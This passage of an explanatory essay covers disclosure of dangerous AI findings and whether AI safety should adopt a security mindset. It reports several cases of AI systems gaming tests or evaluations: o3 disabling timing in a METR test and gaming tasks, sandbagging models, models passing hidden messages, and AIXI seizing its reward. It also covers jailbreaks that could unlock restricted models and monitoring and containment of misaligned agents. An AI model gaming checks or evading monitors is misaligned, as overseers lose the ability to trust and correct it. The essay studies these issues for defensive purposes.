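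Companies can fill part of the gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise this for good-faith reports of ordinary security flaws. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which companies can adopt. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so someone testing one jailbreak on five companies' models may need a promise from each.

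### A drug-design model

In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* that a model for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons and others that appeared to be new. The four researchers had to decide how much to publish about this danger, which no patch could remove.

The researchers published the warning but withheld the structures of the new molecules. They didn't make any of the molecules, so the paper doesn't show that they were as toxic as predicted or that anyone could produce them. The researchers had not previously thought about how their own work could be misused in this way, which was a good reason to alert others in their field.

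Withholding the structures kept a ready-made list from people who couldn't have produced one. It did less to stop experts with similar tools from producing their own. The researchers acknowledged this, writing that they could erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". They suggested that developers offer such models through an interface that lets the developers control who uses them.

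### Anthropic's lattice results

Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Its leading form relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic published an unreleased Claude model's results on these problems, including a new quantum attack. Anthropic had shown the results to several cryptographers two weeks earlier so that a panel could publish an assessment the same day.

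The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack falls far short of breaking the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its importance lies in how its cost grows. If n is the size of each structured component in the lattice and the number of components stays fixed, the cost grows roughly as

n^(c · log n),

where c is a constant. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises this from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. By comparison, an attack whose cost grew as 2ⁿ would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the components larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

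These figures show only the growth. The panel estimates that the real attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards, which is vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components instead of enlarging them. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without this special structure.

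The panel expects improvements to the attack, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the resources needed to break real systems. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also assessed the results and said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

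### Discoveries that stayed secret

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic's publication, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to change their encryption faster. The agencies didn't name the affected systems, and it was unclear whether they meant the lattice results.

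They did not, according to Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) quotes him as saying the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark". He wouldn't identify the algorithms, but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each company had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

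As with many AI flaws, no single vendor can repair a weakness in the mathematics. Everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them, which takes much longer than 90 days. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing them in their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

### Restricted access to models

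A company can withhold a capability as well as a finding. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Anyone could use Fable, but a weaker model answered when Fable's safeguards linked a question to certain topics, such as hacking. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of the questions were harmless. Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

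Anthropic has since changed both what it blocks and who can get access. In August it cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms but still barred work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security teams from October. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos when version 5.2 was released in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

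The main argument for this policy, as for Project Glasswing, is that it gives defenders a head start over attackers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) adds that a company can share a model's results more safely than the model itself. A security product might run Mythos in the background and suggest a patch to the user, without letting the user ask for an exploit. This reduces the risk, but a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw by studying its patch.

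The policy also depends on Fable's safeguards. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, a reliable jailbreak of Fable could give any customer much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. Honest researchers who haven't passed the vetting have to use models that block most security tasks.

### Secrecy and publication

The case for secrecy is strongest when attackers could use a finding at once and defenders need years to respond. Publishing the details of a weakness in widely used encryption could expose every system still using it, as well as messages that attackers had already intercepted and stored, which no later change can protect. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the AI companies' work and use it to make progress of its own.

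But when researchers don't disclose which algorithm is weak, organisations can't prioritise replacing it, and independent cryptographers can't check the finding or look for related weaknesses. Partial disclosure can also cause alarm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the missing details led to speculation that two widely used kinds of encryption, RSA and elliptic curve, were badly damaged or completely broken.

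In this case the officials could at least recommend a remedy without describing the weakness, because moving to post-quantum cryptography protects against it whatever the details are. Secrecy would do more harm if defenders had to know how the attack worked to choose the right defence.

Secrecy also becomes less useful if others are likely to make the same discovery. Suppose that m other groups each have an independent chance q of finding a weakness in any year. The chance that none of them finds it within T years is

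(1 − q)^(mT).

If five groups each have a 20% chance per year of finding a weakness, the chance that none of them has found it is about 33% after one year and 1.2% after four, which is roughly the time left before Britain's 2030 deadline. Nobody knows the true numbers, but Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within months, which suggests the chance of rediscovery isn't small.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts caution about what researchers disclose but opposes slowing the research, because mathematical discoveries won't stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

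VandeHei reports that the US government asked the companies to pause this research. The NSA has disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Either way, the companies have tightened their models' safeguards against developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) calls the safety concerns legitimate but reports that models are refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. Grubbs warns that restrictions could devastate public research and give the NSA the control over the field that it has sought before.

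Vetted access for academic cryptographers, like that for security teams, would partly answer this objection, although companies or governments would still decide who could do the research. People outside such a programme would also benefit if the AI companies published what they had tried, how much effort they had spent on each system and which systems had resisted attack, as the review panel asked.

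## Should AI safety researchers think like attackers?

Cryptographers generally trust an encryption method only after other experts have spent years trying to break it and failed. Some AI safety researchers want their field to adopt this habit, as part of what Schneier called the security mindset.

People who recommend the security mindset often treat two claims as one. The first is that attacking AI systems is a useful way to study them. The second is that making AI safe is at least as hard as making software secure, because something will search for every flaw. A researcher can accept either claim and reject the other without contradiction.

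### From blocking attacks to removing assumptions

In 2013, MIRI complained that people writing about AI safety often seemed to ask how a proposed solution would work instead of how it would fail. It looked for potential hires who would ask how it would fail, for example by asking why a mathematical definition doesn't quite capture what we care about. MIRI added that there was no sense in being infinitely sceptical of results that might help.

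The difference between ordinary engineering and security can be written as two tasks:

- Find a design d that works.
- Find a design d that survives every attack a.

A bridge also has to survive many different winds and loads, but these don't depend on where it is weakest, so an engineer can test the likely ones and add a safety margin. A security engineer faces attackers who search for weak points, and so has to consider attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Each failed attack is only weak evidence that the next one will fail.

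Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, developed the idea of a "security mindset" in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. He says a programmer who imagines attacks and blocks each one has "ordinary paranoia". He uses "security mindset" more narrowly than Schneier, to mean the habit of removing the assumptions that attacks rely on.

His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file in a protected part of the disk. To be safer, they might encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else, then encrypt that key and hide the second key too. If an attacker had an independent one in ten chance of finding each of seven hidden items, they would find all seven only once in ten million tries. But someone who discovers how to read the whole disk gets everything at once, and each new hiding place adds code that might contain the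 bug that lets them read it.

Yudkowsky's alternative is to store only a hash of each password, a code that is easy to compute from the password but extremely hard to reverse. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the two codes. The design no longer relies on the assumption that nobody can read the file. A careful programmer would still protect the file, in case the hash had a hidden weakness. Similarly, Dullien's flat array was safer than his linked list because it contained no addresses for an attacker to change.

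Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI system that improves itself overnight. When told that such a system was unlikely to gain power very quickly, he replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a person to approve more, so that it would be safe whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. The design then depends on measuring improvement correctly, not on assuming it will be slow. The measurement can also fail, as when o3 disabled part of the timing in one of METR's tests, but Yudkowsky thinks that is a better problem to have.

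The dialogue also explains why these ideas might apply when there is no human enemy. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. At a billion random inputs per second, the first failure would take about 10²²⁹⁹ seconds to appear, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Somebody who understands the program might find one of these inputs in an afternoon. Yudkowsky argues that the problem is the selection of bad inputs, whether or not a hostile agent selects them. Karl Sims's evolutionary algorithm, for example, had no intentions, but it still produced simulated creatures that scored well on walking by falling over.

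If something is selecting for failures, even small anomalies deserve attention. The developers of OpenBSD treat every bug that crashes the system as a security flaw, because a crash shows that the program has entered a state they didn't intend. NASA is similarly strict with the software on its space probes, although nobody is attacking them, because it needs to find flaws before they destroy a probe. Such strictness would be a waste of money for most word processors. In AI, anomalous tokens looked like a curiosity until Tang and colleagues linked them to unsafe answers.

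Security experts also judge people by what they have broken. Schneier points out that anyone can invent a system they can't break themselves. As a student, Phil Zimmermann, who later created the encryption program PGP, devised a cipher he thought was uncrackable. Years later he found textbooks that gave breaking it as a simple homework exercise.

AI safety has a comparable case in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the agent's makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent. Nick Hay and others pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Because Hutter had defined AIXI exactly, others could check this objection against the definition. If his proposal had been vaguer, he could have replied that he meant something else.

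### Whether an attacker shows the worst case

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini gives a separate argument for attacking AI systems, which applies even if nobody wants to harm them. He argues that if a determined adversary can't make a system fail, it won't fail by chance either, because the adversary would have found any failure that chance could produce. For example, if somebody trying to make a model deceive its users can't do it, he doesn't expect the model to discover how to by accident.

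The argument holds only if the attacker searches well. Suppose ordinary use causes a failure with probability p, and each of the attacker's attempts is k times as likely to cause one. If the attacker makes n independent attempts without success, the 95% upper limit on p is about

3 / (k × n).

If 3,000 attempts find no failures, and each was k = 1,000 times as likely to find one as a random test, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in a million. With 3,000 random tests, it would be one in a thousand. But a search that finds nothing doesn't show what k is. It can even be less than 1, as with the Sabre designers' attack, which made their own classifier more accurate.

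The attacker must also search the inputs that could occur by chance. Someone who spends an afternoon trying to jailbreak a chatbot learns little about how the chatbot behaves after it has worked alone for a week. Most attacks on image classifiers change each pixel very slightly, so a classifier that withstands them might still fail on images taken in fog.

Carlini's deception example is especially difficult because a model might deceive people only when it has good evidence that nobody is testing it, and an attacker may be unable to fake that evidence. In the 2025 game, auditors had a similar problem with models that deliberately did badly on tests.

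An attacker's success doesn't show that the same failure would happen by chance. Attackers beat the Go program KataGo using positions with large rings of stones, which almost never came up in ordinary games. Such a failure matters in practice mainly if something, such as a hostile user or a training process, selects for it.

### Whether anything is fighting back

Some alignment researchers reject the comparison with security because a training process doesn't adapt to defeat safeguards, as attackers do. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none once attackers adapt. But these researchers think a training method that gives AI systems good values 99% of the time would come very close to solving the alignment problem.

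They also doubt that intuitions from security are a good guide to machine learning. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic procedure usually ruins it, but swapping two neighbouring layers of a neural network often does little damage. Developers can even combine skills by adding together the weight changes from separate rounds of training.

Raising children is another counterexample. Parents don't try to prove in advance that their children will have exactly the right goals, and it would probably go badly if they did. Starvation or torture could make almost anyone act against their values, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Decent people try to avoid such situations, and an AI system with good values might do the same.

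Defenders of the comparison reply that a misaligned AI system would itself be an adversary. The critics agree, so the dispute is mainly about how likely training is to produce one. Training searches an enormous space of possible networks for one that scores well, but the network that scores best may not be what the developer wants. METR's tests suggest this is a real problem, since o3 gamed some of its tasks even though it could recognise that the user wouldn't want it to.

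The critics answer that developers shouldn't reward bad behaviour, though they admit that avoiding this isn't easy. Attacks can help developers avoid it, even if the critics are right about everything else. BenchJack, for example, searches tests for loopholes before a model can learn to exploit them.

The 99% figure applies to a single system. If developers trained 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of bad values, the chance that at least one had them would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The failures might not be independent, because the developers would use the same method each time. The chance of any failure would then be smaller, but a failure could affect many systems at once.

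*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) argues that AI safety will become a security problem as systems grow more powerful. Its example is an imaginary bridge that responds to a small engineering mistake by looking for its own weak points and hiding them until it can bring itself down. The essay contrasts this with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that designers would have to be "rather incompetent" to have no way of correcting a system's objective after unforeseen bad behaviour. Correcting faults as they appear works for most products, but may come too late once a capable adversary controls the system.

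The essay also warns that seeing more of what a system does may only move the problem elsewhere. If prison guards start watching one office, the prisoners digging a tunnel there can move to the next office. Something similar happened in 2026 after OpenAI fixed the flaws its models had used to pass messages.

A commenter on the essay replies that developers should aim never to create a powerful adversary. They might do this by detecting one as it begins to form, before it can work against the detector. The detector would have to be extremely reliable, because a single random failure could produce an adversary that is hard to remove, but it wouldn't have to withstand an attack. On this view, NASA's engineers are a better model than a bank's security team. The commenter assumes that AI progress will be gradual and would be much less optimistic if it came in a sudden jump.

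Some security professionals think that comparing alignment to software security makes alignment sound too easy. *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2022) claims that software security is probably several orders of magnitude easier than alignment, and that few substantial programs could go a year under a million-dollar bounty without a payout. The author offers this as an intuition from long experience, which is good evidence about software but can't show that AI systems fail in the same way.

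If the commenter's plan works, alignment may be easier than security in one respect, but attacks would still help find rare failures. Someone could also believe that alignment is harder than security and still expect little from attacks. If a future system is much better at finding flaws than any human team, a team's failure to find one is weak evidence that the system can't. This is why Yudkowsky puts more weight on removing assumptions than on imagining attacks.

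### Demanding a proof of concept

People can easily invent an attack that sounds convincing but wouldn't work. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* (2023), a writer who posts as lc describes this as an old problem in computer security. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the others, so an expert who lists everything that could go wrong will look wise later. Beginners also underestimate defenders, and are often surprised by how many of their attacks only "almost" work because competent engineers have already anticipated them.

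lc compares this to "seeing ghosts" in chess, when a player imagines threats that aren't on the board and loses by defending against them. The security community's remedy is to give no credit for a claimed flaw until somebody has demonstrated it, ideally in a real product but at least in a toy program.

lc illustrates the benefit with an imaginary conversation set in the 1980s. A partygoer tells the developer of a network program that an oversized message might overwrite the program's instructions. The developer makes the instructions read-only, and years later attackers get in by another route. In a second version, the developer asks for a proof of concept. The partygoer spends eight weeks on one and discovers that the first idea was wrong, because the real danger is that an attacker can change which instruction the program returns to. They can then choose a defence against the actual attack.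 lc admits that a clever attacker will eventually get around this defence too, but the two will have a correct understanding to build on.

The standard can also lead people to dismiss real dangers. lc suggests that flaws like Rowhammer, a memory-chip defect, usually can't be exploited in practice because of small details of real systems. But Dullien gives random bit flips as an example of a flaw that experts wrongly dismissed, so the lack of a proof of concept doesn't show that a flaw is safe.

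Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett et al. expected evidence for the title's claim, but found mostly vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies. They have a stake in the argument, since their critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but their complaint still needs an answer.

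One answer is that some failures are too dangerous to demonstrate. A commenter on lc's post wouldn't want anyone to build a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and proposes the weaker rule that people should either provide a proof of concept or admit they're unsure. This would let researchers discuss dangers they can't demonstrate, as long as they didn't present arguments as observations.

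Researchers can also demonstrate part of a feared failure. For instance, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to game their training tasks and found evidence that one kind of bad behaviour can lead to others. Earlier researchers could only argue that this was possible. The study doesn't show how often this would happen in a far more capable system, or whether people could still correct the system.

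Partial demonstrations are especially valuable because engineers often need many examples before they understand a flaw. *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures* describes its author's yearly tests of one organisation's software, which kept finding the same flaw because the developers only blocked the particular inputs in the previous report. The whole software industry took a long time to learn how to fix such flaws properly. The paper therefore recommends collecting examples well past the point where another one seems useful, but predicts that alignment researchers will have few real ones, since the first serious failure might be fatal. Researchers have since recorded many milder failures, including thousands of cases of agents gaming tests.

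### Whether there is a security mindset to learn

Most of this debate assumes that a security mindset exists and that researchers could adopt it, but there is little evidence that a single attitude enables people to think like attackers. Some educators suggest that several attitudes are useful, and that people need different ones depending on their role in building a system.

*The security mindset: characteristics, development, and consequences* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having the mindset. It divides the mindset into three connected aspects: monitoring for possible anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter. In Schneier's story of the car dealership, the student was monitoring when she noticed that a surname was enough to collect a car. Working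 out who else could collect one would be investigating, and considering the dealership's insurance would be evaluating.

The three aspects develop in different ways, so practice at one may not improve the others. The professionals mostly spoke well of the mindset, but some described pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to their personal relationships. The study can't show that the participants find more flaws than their colleagues, because it has no comparison group and includes only people who already believed they had the mindset.

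Yudkowsky thinks the deeper part of the mindset is very hard to teach, although practice helps. If a few slogans were enough, he argues, the internet would be much more secure. More encouragingly, Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025) found in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?* that computer science students could reason meaningfully about security without having taken a course in it. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* (2025) reports that developers on two question-and-answer sites question assumptions and think adversarially, much like the professionals in the interviews. But people who choose to discuss phishing online are probably more interested in security than most developers. Both studies also examine how people reason about security, which is easier than designing a secure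 system.

Adam Shostack, who worked on security at Microsoft, thinks "think like an attacker" is bad advice for most people, even if some can follow it. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), he compares it to telling someone to think like a professional chef. Most people don't know how a chef plans a menu or cooks a hundred dinners in an hour, and most engineers know just as little about how attackers work. According to IAPP's *Threat Modeling*, a review of his book on the subject, he also warns that the advice "may lead you to focus on the wrong threats". In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, he still wants defenders to pay attention to what real attackers do, but doesn't think they have to imagine being attackers.

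Shostack prefers to start from the software's design, which its engineers already know. Microsoft asked the teams that built each feature to look for threats, instead of leaving this to a central group of experts. This got everyone thinking about security early, but the company had to give the teams very specific instructions.

The cryptographer John Kelsey defended the original advice in a comment on Shostack's post. As a consultant, he often found major problems just by sitting with a system's designer and asking why he couldn't do this or that. The designer usually had all the information needed to find the attack but had been looking for reasons attacks were impossible. Kelsey suspects that the mindset is partly a talent, though he says he has no data. His experience suggests that designers can benefit from someone else's having the mindset without acquiring it themselves.

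That would also make the advice easier for AI safety teams to follow. *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures* reports that it was difficult to develop the mindset in most software engineers, but that having one or two "champions" on a team greatly improved the team's chances. It also describes asking teams to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as what happens if a customer of an online shop tries to pay a negative amount. Procedures can help too, since a reviewer can apply Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checks for defences without thinking like an attacker.

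### When the attacker is an AI agent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) compares AI safety to a building's structural integrity and AI security to the systems that keep intruders out. The distinction is useful for ordinary accidents and attacks, but a misaligned AI system fits both categories because it would be a structural fault that behaves like an intruder.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore borrows methods that companies use against untrusted software and dishonest employees. It recommends running the AI system in an environment it can't escape, treating it as a separate party in the security system, and monitoring it for behaviour that suggests an attack. It describes this work as being at an especially early stage. Earlier security work has made vulnerabilities much more expensive for people to find, and according to the paper, similar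 efforts should make a misaligned AI system's task substantially harder too. Models such as Mythos Preview have since weakened some of that protection because they can find flaws cheaply.

Shostack's objection is even stronger when the attacker isn't human, since engineers who can't imagine a burglar's working day will find it harder to imagine an AI agent's. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach. It calls for a catalogue of the ways agents could attack infrastructure, including which abilities they have that people lack and vice versa, and for tests of whether agents turn to attacks when under pressure to finish a task. Researchers can run the same agent thousands of times and read what it did, which they can't do with burglars. The results are less informative if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

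The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour planted in AI models, says AI researchers need a security-focused mindset. It also recommends that developers measure security and resilience alongside performance. It is easier to check whether developers take these measurements than whether they have the right mindset.

Zhuo and colleagues recommend training attacking agents, which would also reduce the need for people to imagine every attack. In Go, for example, people learned the ring strategy from an automated attacker.
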